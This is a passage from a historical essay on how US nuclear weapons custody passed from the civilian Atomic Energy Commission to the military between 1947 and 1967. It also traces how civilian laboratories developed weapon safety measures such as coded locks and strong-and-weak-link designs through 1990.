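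Scientists could still lose their work, which for most people on the project was probably a more realistic worry than a trial. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of everyone the AEC employed and of anyone else who needed access to Restricted Data, and the commission then decided whether to grant that access.

Some of the first bill's language survived in the Act, which says that the AEC should permit and encourage the spread of scientific information to allow the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" that science needs. But this came second to the common defense and security, and the commission was free to decide what was safe. Publication had been the rule for basic science in the December bill, but by August scientists needed the commission to release anything within the definition of Restricted Data before they could publish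 it.

### Why the civilian law was so secretive

The President and the Bomb attributes the heavy punishments to last-minute changes, which it says thwarted some of the scientists' goals. The spy case and fear of the Soviet Union explain much of this, but it also mattered that the senators had never accepted the scientists' claim that there was no secret to keep.

The severe secrecy probably had a political reason too. Once the committee had reduced the question to whether civilians or soldiers should guard the secret, supporters of a civilian commission had to show that civilians would guard it well. The easiest way was to give the commission strict rules and frightening penalties. This greatly weakened Groves's complaint about poor security and let senators vote against military control without seeming careless about espionage. If this is right, secrecy helped to win civilian control, much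 as the liaison committee did.

Plans for international control also encouraged secrecy, although many of their supporters wanted more openness. According to a history of the AEC in ICAAD's online collection of nuclear documents, the American plan for international control, then before the United Nations, influenced the Act's provisions. Anyone who hoped to offer atomic information in exchange for inspections and safeguards had a reason to withhold it until other countries agreed.

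The Act's rules applied to allies as well, with no exception for Britain, which had sent scientists to the Manhattan Project. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Hyde Park, New York, to keep cooperating after the war. But the American copy of that agreement was lost among Roosevelt's papers after his death, and *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that American officials were puzzled when the British mentioned it.

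### The handover

The Act required the president to transfer the Army's atomic property to the commission, including all fissionable material, all atomic weapons and their parts, and the plants, patents, technical records and contracts. Truman first had to appoint commissioners. He chose David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, as chairman. Bacher, who had made the Army sign for the first plutonium core, became the commission's only scientist. Another member, the banker Lewis Strauss, had risen to rear admiral in the naval reserve during the war.

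On 31 December 1946 Truman signed Executive Order 9816, which transferred the property and personnel, and the AEC took over on 1 January 1947.

For most people on the project, very little changed that morning. Congress had let the AEC keep the Army's contracts in force, so the same companies and universities kept running the same sites. Congress had also foreseen that the FBI would need time to investigate everyone. Until it finished, anyone the Manhattan District had trusted with secret information could still have access to it, and the AEC could hire anyone the District had employed.

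## Who held the bombs, 1947 to 1967

The AEC took over very few bombs in January 1947, and none of them was ready to use. The commission left the number out of its written report, so Lilienthal went to the White House on 3 April and told Truman in person that there were about 13. Nobody had assembled any of them, and there were no competent teams to do it. Truman was shocked, according to the once-secret *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). That history, by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes how the armed forces got the weapons back over the next twenty years.

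In December 1946, before the handover, the War Department was already asking to keep some bombs and fissionable material in military storage. The AEC put off the question, according to Wainstein's declassified 1975 study, *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*.

### How civilian custody worked

The bombs of this period came in two parts: the fissionable core, which engineers called the capsule, and the rest of the weapon. A crew had to put the two together before use, because a bomb without its core could not produce a nuclear explosion. At first the AEC held both parts, except when it lent weapons to the forces for short exercises.

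Soldiers did much of the work of guarding and maintaining the bombs. In January 1947 the services set up the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, under Groves, to handle the military side of atomic energy. Its people guarded the weapons and learned to assemble them. By 1950 it had about 1,500 trained staff. At one storage site, code-named Baker, the AEC had 11 employees and the military had about 500 people, including two assembly teams of 77 and about 200 guards. The soldiers inspected, maintained and modified the weapons under AEC supervision. The AEC did not have enough staff to do this work and had no plans to hire more.

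To release a weapon for use, the president had to issue a directive. The AEC and the military then notified their field offices, the field offices notified the storage sites, and the AEC's custodian at each site handed the weapons to an officer. In 1953 the AEC estimated that an order would take twelve minutes to get from the president to a storage site. Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, thought the estimate assumed ideal conditions, since in a real emergency officials would have to reach many people in scattered places.

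In the early years, the paperwork caused only a small part of the delay. At the start of 1948 the country had two teams that could assemble bombs, and each needed 24 to 36 hours per bomb. General George Kenney, who commanded the Air Force's atomic bombers, said it would take up to five days to get a single loaded plane into the air and up to 30 days to launch an attack by a full bomber group. Kenney wanted the Air Force to control the stockpile, but he also wanted simpler bombs and more assembly teams, which would have saved much more time.

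### The dispute of 1948

In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, asked Lilienthal to give the armed forces "actual custody of the completed weapons" so they could use them at any time. Lilienthal was not very impressed. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor as director of Los Alamos, thought the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain.

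The request became more urgent in 1948, after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February and as Soviet pressure on Berlin grew. In late May the two sides met in New Mexico to debate it. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the second volume of the AEC's official history, describes the meeting in detail.

Bradbury deliberately avoided the subject of civilian control and talked about engineering. That spring's tests in the Pacific had made almost every component in the stockpile obsolete. Los Alamos could not just send the Army replacement parts, because many of the weapons would have to come back to the laboratory's engineers for rebuilding. Routine inspections also helped the laboratory learn how to improve the designs, and Bradbury doubted that even the best military technicians could do that work. He thought that in an emergency, good procedures mattered more than whether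 the custodians were military or civilian.

General Kenneth Nichols, who had replaced Groves at the Special Weapons Project, answered with two military principles. Every weapon in a battle plan had to be under a single command, and people could rely on a weapon only if they had taken it apart, repaired it and reassembled it themselves. In a memorandum he added that dividing a job between "two masters" invited failure, even if both were conscientious, because each might misunderstand what the other was doing.

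Donald Carpenter, a businessman who had replaced Brereton as chairman of the liaison committee, thought the two sides could compromise by having the military hold the weapons and let the laboratory's scientists in to study them. But he had the minutes of the meeting drafted as if the commissioners would agree, and they took this as an attempt to force them to. The AEC's General Advisory Committee, under Oppenheimer, was less firm than the commissioners had hoped. Most of its members seemed to think the military could learn the technical work in time, and they suggested transferring part of the stockpile. Neither side was likely to accept a partial transfer, since both were arguing about a principle.

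In June Lilienthal told James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, that a message could get from the president to the weapons base at Albuquerque in thirty minutes. Royall, who had helped draft the War Department's bill in 1945 and was now secretary of the Army, did not seem to know about this procedure. Lilienthal conceded that the AEC could not keep custody of weapons at bases in England.

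Truman had largely decided before he heard the case. On 30 June he told his counsel, Clark Clifford, that as long as he was in the White House he would oppose giving the weapons to the military unless they were needed and he ordered it. On 15 July he told Forrestal that he did not want to have "some dashing lieutenant-colonel decide when would be the proper time to drop ...".

The formal hearing, on 21 July, lasted fifteen minutes, according to Lilienthal's notes, *Meeting with the President* (1948). The Berlin blockade was four weeks old. Carpenter read out Forrestal's memorandum, which gave four reasons for a transfer:

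- Divided responsibility could cause confusion and delay in a surprise attack.
- The people who would use the bomb had to know it well and trust it.
- The forces could store bombs closer to where they would need them.
- Military experience with the bombs would help to improve the designs.

The memorandum also said that the forces would need four months to prepare to take the weapons, so a transfer could not have helped much if war had broken out over Berlin that summer.

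Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, recounts that the reading annoyed Truman, who snapped "I can read" when Carpenter started reading the supporting papers. Lilienthal spoke informally instead. He said that the technical questions were not decisive and that the real issue was national policy, which Truman had thought about more than anyone alive. He also pointed out that the law already let the president transfer weapons in an emergency.

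The military side then hurt its own case. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, compared the bomb to goods that a company improves by listening to its salesmen. He also mentioned a Los Alamos scientist who thought the country should not use it. Truman said he agreed, unless it was absolutely necessary. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," he told them, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Royall complained that spending 98 percent of the atomic energy money on weapons made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Forrestal's record, *Meeting at the White House* (1948), is much drier. It ends with Truman saying that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it.

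Two days later Truman refused the request, and on 24 July he publicly called custody of atomic weapons a "proper function of the civil authorities". His formal reply to Forrestal gave four reasons: public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements, and the world situation. According to Forrestal's diary, Truman said privately that the coming election was also a factor and that they could look at the question again afterwards.

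Another reason may have been that Truman distrusted the particular generals and admirals then in charge. In May he had given each of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, a written reprimand because Forrestal could not get them to follow his instructions. James Webb, the budget director, told Lilienthal that handing atomic bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a terrible prospect. Wainstein thinks the quarrels between the services may have hardened Truman's view. If so, his commitment to civilian custody was weaker than his public statement suggests.

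The refusal did not settle who could order an attack, and the 1946 Act had not addressed the question. Royall had suggested in May that the Joint Chiefs might authorise the use of atomic bombs themselves. In September the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, concluded in a paper called NSC-30 that the decision belonged to the president. Wellerstein calls it the first official document to set down a rule that had been in force since Truman stopped the atomic bombing of Japan in 1945.

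### Korea and the first transfers

On 6 April 1949 Truman told the AEC's scientific advisers that the custody question would stay settled as long as he had anything to do with it. By then the technical argument for civilian custody was weakening. In 1948 the liaison committee had listed what custody involved: accounting for the weapons, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for training and scientific study. Within two years soldiers were doing much of this at the storage sites.

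In March 1950 the AEC itself proposed handing over the non-nuclear parts. On 14 June Truman approved the transfer of 90 sets for training. The Korean War began eleven days later, and the Joint Chiefs asked to keep non-nuclear parts in Britain, so that in a wider war they would only have to fly the small cores across the Atlantic. Truman agreed. (The Defense Department's history dates the meeting behind this request to 10 June, which must be a slip for July, since the meeting took place after the war began.) By the end of July there were 89 sets in Britain. More went to Guam and to the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea*, which had either 11 or 15 sets, depending on the source.

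The cores stayed with the AEC in the United States until 6 April 1951. When Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor as chairman, learned that the Joint Chiefs had asked for some complete weapons, he telephoned the White House. Truman called him in that afternoon but had already decided to approve the transfer. According to Y-12's *AEC and control of nuclear weapons*, he did so because Chinese and Soviet forces were gathering near Korea and he feared that they would drive the Americans out.

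Truman transferred nine bombs and put General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff and a nephew of the senator, in charge of them as his personal representative. The bombs reached Guam in late June. Dean came away with only the impression that Truman would consult the AEC and the State Department before using them.

Y-12 describes this as the end of exclusive civilian control, with the military "once again in control of the actual weapons". Exclusive civilian control did end, but the quoted phrase is misleading, because the AEC still had 429 of the country's 438 bombs that summer. Hewlett and Duncan more modestly call the change a "break in civilian custody".

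The AEC no longer resisted military custody very strongly. In March 1951 its chairman told the liaison committee that AEC custody was an empty concept, given how much the military already did. In April the AEC and the committee proposed giving the armed forces enough cores to match the non-nuclear parts they had overseas. The Joint Chiefs, who had been asking for custody for years, rejected the proposal as untimely, without explanation.

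### How the military share grew

In September 1952 Truman approved a rule giving the Defense Department custody of all atomic weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as "operational flexibility and military readiness" required. That wording was broad enough to justify almost any number, but each transfer still needed the president's approval. In June 1953 President Eisenhower let the forces have one core for each set of non-nuclear parts they held at Guam and on ships, and the numbers then rose quickly.

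| End of June | Held by the AEC | Held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The figures for how many bombs the AEC and the military each held come from Wainstein, and the totals match those in the Defense Department's history. Hewlett and Duncan had seen the stockpile figures but could not print them because they were still secret in 1972. The AEC lost its majority because most of the new bombs went to the military, though it then held far more bombs than it had under Truman.

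Eisenhower made one large exception in August 1955, when he decided that the AEC would keep custody of weapons of more than 600 kilotons, about thirty times the power of the Nagasaki bomb, even at military bases. The AEC therefore had to send civilian custodians to bomber bases and warships to look after the cores.

This arrangement hampered military operations. If a base commander feared an attack and sent the bombers away to save them, the planes could carry the bombs but not the cores, so they would have to land for the cores before they could strike. In April 1956, Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, complained about this to Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman. He added that a civilian's presence on a warship could reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying, however good the cover story.

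The AEC gave way by stages. In June 1956 it agreed that military officers could act as its custodians on ships, and from February 1957 they did so wherever the large weapons were dispersed. The commander of a bomber base could now hold, on the AEC's behalf, the same bombs his base was waiting to drop. This seems to have protected only the AEC's legal title to custody. In February 1959 Eisenhower ended the exception and gave the military custody of all the weapons at its bases. According to the Defense Department's history, the military then had about 82 percent of the stockpile, but the history's own table implies 68 percent for June, and it does not explain the difference.

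### Why the AEC let go

The Korean War led to the first transfers, but the military had received only nine complete bombs by the time the fighting stopped. The larger change came afterwards and had more to do with the need to respond quickly to an attack. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1953 it had a stockpile and aircraft to deliver it. That year Kyes repeated Forrestal's arguments about divided command, which were much stronger than in 1948 because a surprise atomic attack was now possible.

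A practice alert in June 1955 then showed serious delays in releasing weapons. In April 1956 Eisenhower approved an automatic procedure. If one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, the AEC's custodians would hand over every finished weapon without waiting for the president. Missiles made the problem worse. By the 1960s warheads were on missiles in silos and submarines, and the time for a decision had fallen from hours to minutes. A civilian custodian could hardly store a warhead separately and also keep it ready to launch.

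The design of the weapons changed too. Separate cores had let presidents give up custody gradually, first sending the casings abroad while keeping the cores at home. Wainstein considers this the key to how the dispute was resolved. In the newer sealed-pit weapons, the core was built into the bomb or warhead, so the AEC could no longer hold it separately. Eisenhower's plan for 1959 assigned sealed-pit weapons to air defence and anti-submarine forces, which needed to react quickly.

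By 1966 the AEC was due to keep only 1,800 weapons, about 6 percent of the stockpile, at eight military storage sites. Glenn Seaborg, its chairman, proposed giving them up, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. The two agencies spent longer arguing over how to describe the AEC's remaining responsibilities than over the weapons. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967, and the agencies signed the new agreement in March.

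### Did civilian custody restrain anyone?

The AEC could not have stopped a president. Truman decided on the 1951 transfer without consulting Dean, and the Act allowed him to. The 11 civilians at Site Baker could not have kept 500 soldiers out by force either. Civilian custody also probably did not hold back American war plans very much in the 1940s, when there were few bombs and hardly anyone to assemble them. Military planners complained more that they did not know whether the president would let them use the bomb at all, and they still would not have known if they had been given custody.

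But custody did put a physical step between the president's authority and the weapons. A general who wanted to use a bomb without permission would have had to get its core from someone who worked for a different agency and was waiting for a different order. That was a safeguard against the lieutenant colonel Truman worried about, though nobody seems to have tested it. The best evidence that it worked is the Joint Chiefs' complaints in 1956, since they would not have minded the custodians so much if the role had been only symbolic.

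Eisenhower loosened control over both the custody and the use of nuclear weapons. When he approved the automatic transfers in 1956, he also gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. In 1960 he tightened the transfer procedure, so that only the Joint Chiefs or someone above them could order the AEC to release its remaining weapons. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* argues that the United States relies on presidential authority to keep nuclear weapons under civilian control, but that this solution is precarious because presidents may make concessions to military expertise. The 1956 permission looks like such a concession.

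The political scientist Peter Feaver gives the fullest account of this history in *Guarding the guardians*. He distinguishes assertive control, in which civilians keep a close hold on the weapons, from delegative control, in which they leave more to the military. The choice is hard because a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never go off otherwise, and measures that help with one can hurt the other. Feaver dates assertive control from the 1946 Act, finds a breach in it between 1950 and 1952, and describes a shift to delegation from 1953 to 1958.

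He then sees assertive control returning between 1959 and 1962, although the military gained custody of the largest bombs in 1959 and its share of the stockpile kept growing. Both can be true if civilians had begun to find other ways to control weapons they no longer held, such as the electronic locks engineers were then developing.

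## Civilian laboratories and the safety of weapons, 1950s to 1990

The AEC gave up custody of the bombs, but its laboratories kept designing them. Los Alamos and a second laboratory, at Livermore in California, designed the nuclear parts. Sandia, in Albuquerque, engineered most of the rest, including the electrical system that arms and fires a weapon. The armed services set the requirements, such as a bomb's size and explosive power, and stored and operated what the laboratories delivered. The engineers responsible for a bomb's safety therefore worked for a different agency from the crews who would drop it.

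Sandia nearly lost much of this work in 1952, when the AEC and the Defense Department were arguing over who should design what. William Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, credits Sandia's president, Donald Quarles, with saving it. Stevens worked on weapon safety for three decades, mostly at Sandia, so he is not a neutral source, but he often criticizes the lab.

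The 1953 agreement that settled the dispute did not mention safety. This was reasonable at the time because the cores were still kept separate from the bombs. The sealed-pit weapons that entered the stockpile from 1957 removed that protection. Around the same time, the Air Force began keeping loaded bombers on alert.

Military officers carried out the first thorough safety review of the new sealed weapons, which the civilian laboratories had designed. Quarles, by then secretary of the Air Force, was worried about the weapons, and a board of officers under Captain William Klee of the Navy reviewed 14 projects that used them. In March 1957 the board made 18 recommendations, some calling for fundamental changes to Sandia's designs. Some people at Sandia accused the officers of nit-picking, but the laboratories spent the next year working out remedies.

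From 1960 each service had a permanent group to study the safety of its nuclear weapons. The groups were to seek the maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements". Sandia sent a technical adviser, who had no vote.

### Always and never

The conflict Feaver describes, between making a weapon always work on order and making sure it never goes off otherwise, arises even in a simple circuit. Suppose a switch in the firing circuit fails to close one time in a thousand when it should, and closes one time in a thousand when it shouldn't. With two such switches in a row, so that both must close, the chance of an accidental firing falls to one in a million, but the chance of a dud roughly doubles, to two in a thousand. With the switches side by side, so that either can fire the weapon, the figures are reversed. Both calculations assume that the switches fail independently, but a fire or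 a crash can easily make both fail together.

In the 1940s the designers cared mainly that a bomb would always work when used. The country had material for only a few bombs, and Los Alamos wanted fewer than one dud in 50,000 uses. In the early 1950s, with more material coming, a joint committee relaxed the goal to one in 100 to simplify design and production. The change also left more room for safety switches.

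As a young Army officer in 1952 or 1953, Stevens saw how badly intuition about weapon safety could fail. During a training exercise, a technician noticed that battery power had reached a warhead's circuits too early and pulled out the arming plug to make the warhead safe. Pulling it fired the detonators. They were dummies, but in a real warhead they would have set off hundreds of pounds of explosive and killed everyone in the building.

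### One-point safety

An implosion bomb sets off a shell of high explosive at many points at once to squeeze the core evenly. A crash or a fire would most likely set the explosive off at a single point, squeezing the core unevenly. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

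For years the laboratories and the Defense Department disagreed about what the one-in-a-million limit applied to. Los Alamos had found a design in which a detonation at one point had about a one in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. An accident would start at that point perhaps one time in 1,000, so the combined chance was about one in a million. In April 1968 the Defense Department ruled out this reasoning by requiring that the chance of a nuclear yield be no more than one in a million even if the explosive had already detonated at the worst possible point. For a weapon like the one at Los Alamos, this made the standard a thousand times stricter. The safety also had to be inherent in the design, so the laboratories could no longer meet the standard by putting inert material inside the core and removing it before use.

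Two accidents tested the principle. In 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with a tanker over Palomares, in Spain, and the explosive in two of its four bombs detonated when they hit the ground. In 1968 another B-52 crashed and burned on the ice near Thule, in Greenland, and explosive detonated there too. Neither accident produced a nuclear explosion, but both scattered plutonium, which one-point safety does not prevent. At Palomares the United States had to remove about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation.

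### Goldsboro, January 1961

One-point safety protects against an accident that sets off the explosive directly. It does not help if the electrical system fires all the detonators together, as it would in war. That was the danger at Goldsboro, North Carolina, where the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed in flight. Two bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up at between 2,000 and 10,000 feet. One came down by parachute with little damage, while the other fell freely and broke apart. Neither exploded, but three of the eight crew died. The Air Force dug 50 feet into waterlogged farmland but could not find one part of the broken bomb, which contained uranium. It then bought the right to stop anyone else from digging there.

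The design of these bombs' safety switches goes back to a disagreement at Sandia in 1955, about six years earlier. Project leaders there disagreed about how many switches should separate a bomb's batteries from its firing system. Don Cotter wanted two, one in the low-voltage circuit and one in the high-voltage. Lee Hollingsworth thought the low-voltage switch was enough. They could not settle it, so each built his own weapons his own way. Both were in charge of developing bombs, and Stevens notes that nobody in the discussion had much independence from the projects under review.

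Stevens writes that this difference later proved important and refers the reader to Goldsboro. Classification rules kept him from describing what investigators found inside the bombs, but he presumably means that they had one switch where Cotter would have put two.

After the Klee board's report, Sandia reviewed its designs again and developed a modification that would have made this type of bomb respond better to such an accident. By January 1961 the modification was available as a kit, but the Air Force had not yet installed it in these bombs. After the crash, the Air Force took all bombs of this type off alert and kept them in storage until they had been modified.

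The Goldsboro accident is evidence both for and against separating the designers of weapons from their users. Civilian engineers had found the weakness and designed a remedy before the accident, though only after officers had pushed them to look. But the engineers could not install the remedy themselves, and Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether the services had fitted a safety modification on time. Routine safety reviews would have caught a missing modification, but usually years later.

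The division of labour worked better in 1962, when crews removed four bombs from an aircraft at an overseas base and found the high-voltage safety switches in the armed position. The Defense Department did not class this as an accident, so it did not have to send a response team. Paul Souder of Sandia spent seven months investigating anyway and found that a loose nut in an Air Force junction box had connected an obsolete heating circuit to the arming line.

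### Coded locks

Safety switches protect against accidents, but they do not stop someone who has the weapon from using it without permission. This worried members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy when they toured bases in Europe in December 1960. Allied units were then receiving American nuclear weapons, which Americans were supposed to keep in their custody. The committee came home very critical of the arrangements.

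Harold Agnew of Los Alamos had gone along as scientific adviser. Earlier that year, Sandia engineers had shown him a coded switch that their colleague Don Wilkes had invented for demolition charges. Many weapons carried sensors that kept the arming circuit open until they detected the acceleration of flight. A demolition charge never flies, so Wilkes's switch kept the circuit open until it received an unusual series of electrical pulses. Agnew realised that the switch could serve as a lock if the series were kept secret.

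The device became known as a permissive action link, and the first version worked roughly like this:

1. A motor-driven switch inside the weapon interrupts the arming circuit.
2. When the president authorises use, the crew receives a code.
3. The crew enters it in a control box outside the weapon, which sends the matching pulses through a cable.
4. If the pulses are right, the switch closes. The weapon can then be armed in the normal way, but the ordinary safety switches still have to close as well.

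Three military-led committees studied the idea in 1961 and 1962, and some of the studies concluded that good guards were enough. The services also insisted on changing the name from "prescribed action link" because they thought it mattered who was giving permission to whom. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons supporting NATO and told the AEC's laboratories to develop better ones. The AEC received about $23 million for the work.

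The first switch was not secure enough. It was noisy, and specialists at the National Security Agency, the government's codebreakers, spent about two weeks trying to pick it and failed. But John Kane, who worked in the same group as Wilkes, kept trying and found a way. No military service had written a specification for what the locks had to withstand, so Sandia then paid outside firms and set up its own team to attack its designs.

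The engineers kept the locks separate from the safety switches because a lock should open as soon as the order arrives, so that the weapon is ready, whereas a safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is on its way to the target.

The locks are probably the best evidence that having people outside the services work on weapons helped. A civilian laboratory had the device, a congressional committee found the problem, and a president gave the order. Many officers resented the result. But the order covered only weapons in NATO roles. As late as 1990, the crew of a Navy missile submarine needed an order from outside to launch, but could physically launch without a code.

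### The 1968 criteria

The laboratories also had to know how safe a weapon needed to be. Until the late 1960s, a typical requirement limited the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a million, without making clear whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee, realized that if it meant per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons would have about a one in 100 chance of at least one accidental detonation, which no politician could accept.

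After consulting Sandia's engineers, Walske issued new standards on 14 March 1968. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints them. The standards limited the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and to one in a million for each weapon exposed to abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire.

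For small probabilities, the risk for the whole stockpile is roughly the risk per weapon multiplied by the number of weapons. Walske used a round figure of 10,000 weapons, but the real stockpile was nearer 30,000.

| Standard | Limit per weapon | 10,000 weapons | 30,000 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old requirement, read as per weapon | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 1968, normal conditions | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |

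The second limit depends on the number of accidents, not the size of the stockpile. If a hundred weapons went through severe accidents and each just met the standard, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would be one in 10,000. The earliest sealed-pit weapons had looser requirements, between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000. If these also applied per accident, the same hundred weapons would have carried a risk of between one in 200 and one in 1,000.

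Walske wrote the new limits as standard paragraphs for the requirements of future weapons. He told the AEC that he did not expect them to add to the cost or time of development. He could say this more easily because the limits did not require rebuilding the thousands of weapons already in service.

### Strong links and weak links

Sandia had no department devoted to designing safer weapons until 1968. Shortly before that, Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its Livermore branch, pointed out in a memorandum called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" how few people worked on safety compared with reliability. Sandia's managers recalled the memorandum and kept a single copy on file, but they did take up his complaint. Jack Howard, a vice president, held what Stevens believes was the laboratory's first management review of nuclear safety, and Stevens soon had a small department with orders to find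 a new approach.

By 1972 Sandia had one. Earlier switches generally closed when they received 28 volts, and in a burning or crushed aircraft a stray wire can easily supply 28 volts. The new system has three parts:

- **An exclusion region.** A metal barrier surrounds the electrical parts that fire the detonators and keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through two switches, called strong links.
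- **Two strong links.** One closes only on a special coded signal from the operator. The other closes only when it senses the right motion, such as the spin or acceleration of a real flight. Both should stay open through a severe accident.
- **A weak link.** This is a part the weapon cannot fire without, such as a capacitor, that fails permanently at a lower temperature than the strong links can survive. In a fierce fire, the weapon becomes a dud before its protection gives way.

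Tests gave engineers confidence that a single strong link would fail to isolate the warhead less than one time in a thousand. Two independent links therefore meet Walske's limit of one in a million. The weak link protects against fires in which both strong links might fail together.

### The campaign to fix the old weapons

The first bomb with the new system entered the stockpile in 1977. In the meantime, thousands of older bombs sat on or near aircraft ready to take off. Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, reviewed them within months, concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk, and proposed refitting them.

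The first objections came from Sandia, where two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued in February 1974 that a refit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. They won the argument. In April Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the AEC's weapons division, and got little response.

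On 15 November 1974 Fowler put the warning in writing. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon over the next decade and replacing four more. Until then, he wanted the secretary of defense to know about the risk and the older weapons to be on alert only where national security absolutely required it.

Defense officials mostly responded by asking for detailed studies of each weapon. Stevens considered this a delaying tactic, though he admired the joint study that followed. Don Cotter, who had argued for the second switch in 1955, was by then chairman of the Military Liaison Committee. When he and Graves came to Sandia to see circuit boards and other parts that had been through fires and crashes, both reacted angrily. Cotter still knew at least as much about bombs as he had at Sandia, but he now had to answer for forces that would have weapons taken off alert.

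The services objected partly because of money, since the programme for improving old weapons had a limited budget and new weapons came first within it. They also objected on grounds of reliability and readiness, because every extra switch had to work in war. One example is the first bomb with strong links, a version of the B61. The ageing F-4 fighter could not send the special signal in flight, so Stevens wanted ground crews to send it when they entered the lock code. The Air Force instead bypassed the switch when it loaded the bomb, and aircraft stood on alert with one of the two new protections disabled.

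Sandia's engineers kept up the campaign for years. They had given about 245 briefings by mid-1985, and by 1990 had briefed some 5,000 people.

### What the Drell panel found

In 1990 the warnings became public, and the government took a short-range missile called SRAM-A off its alert bombers and modified some nuclear artillery shells. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to examine the whole stockpile, and they published part of their findings in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990). Sidney Drell of Stanford University chaired the panel. John Foster had worked on locks at Livermore and later run research at the Pentagon, so he knew both sides of the dispute.

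The panel found that 52 percent of the stockpile had strong and weak links, 18 years after Sandia had developed them. The rest did not meet the 1968 criteria. An earlier presidential task group had been distressed that the government identified the technical remedies in 1973 but did not start modifying weapons until 1984. Engineers had been raising concerns about the SRAM-A missile since 1974, but many stayed on alert until June 1990. The panel saw no technical reason for the delay and called the new electrical system relatively simple and inexpensive, so the objection on cost looks weak.

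Only a quarter of the stockpile had insensitive high explosive, which makes it much less likely that a crash will scatter plutonium. Conventional explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs at least 1,200. But the insensitive kind has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound. In 1983 officials chose conventional explosive for the Navy's new Trident II missile. The safer kind would have meant weaker warheads, seven per missile instead of eight, or about 10 percent less range. Officials therefore had a military reason for this choice, which they lacked for much of the delay in fitting the electrical system.

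The laboratories had also underestimated the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation in some of their own warheads. They discovered this in the late 1980s, when faster computers let them calculate nuclear detonations in three dimensions instead of two.

### Did the separation make weapons safer?

Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, told Congress that the weapons had a perfect nuclear safety record because no accident had ever produced a nuclear explosion. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* goes further, arguing that the money for safety upgrades would prevent far more harm if spent on other federal programmes.

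The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The B-52s that crashed at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule, and another in Maryland in 1964, carried 12 bombs between them. Even if each bomb had had a one in 100 chance of a nuclear explosion, 10,000 times the 1968 limit, there would have been a nearly 90% chance that none would have produced one. The study group's comparison has a similar problem, since past injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a rare accident that could destroy a city.

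A better test would compare Sandia with designers who worked for a military service. The Army's designers at Picatinny Arsenal developed the arming and firing systems for its missiles. Stevens was appalled by how primitive their technology was, but he was also their competitor. In 1975 Sandia and Picatinny competed to design these systems for two versions of the Pershing II missile, and an Army selection board chose Sandia for both. A higher Army authority then gave one version back to Picatinny on nuclear safety grounds that Stevens found unconvincing. The board's decision is stronger evidence than Stevens's opinion because the board rejected the Army's own arsenal, but it was judging more than safety.

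On the whole, separate designers seem to have been good at producing safer designs but poor at getting them into service. The military services owned the weapons and had the stronger position on the committees that decided what to fix. The service that used a weapon always chaired its safety study group, and most of the group's members reported to that service. Two of the three members of the Nuclear Weapons Council, which settled disputes between the Departments of Defense and Energy, came from Defense. The civilian side had also neglected its share of the work. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the laboratories, left its top weapons post vacant or filled by an acting official for more than three years.

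The House Armed Services Committee panel wanted the Energy Department's member to chair the council on safety matters. It also wanted teams from both departments to challenge each design, using only people who had not helped develop it. In any dispute, the burden would be on officials to prove that the weapon was safe. The panel also objected to a rule, dating from the 1946 Act, that still required an active officer to fill the Energy Department's senior military post. That officer now chaired the committee responsible for raising safety problems. Some of the other members outranked the chairman, and the panel thought that pressing them on safety could end an officer's career.

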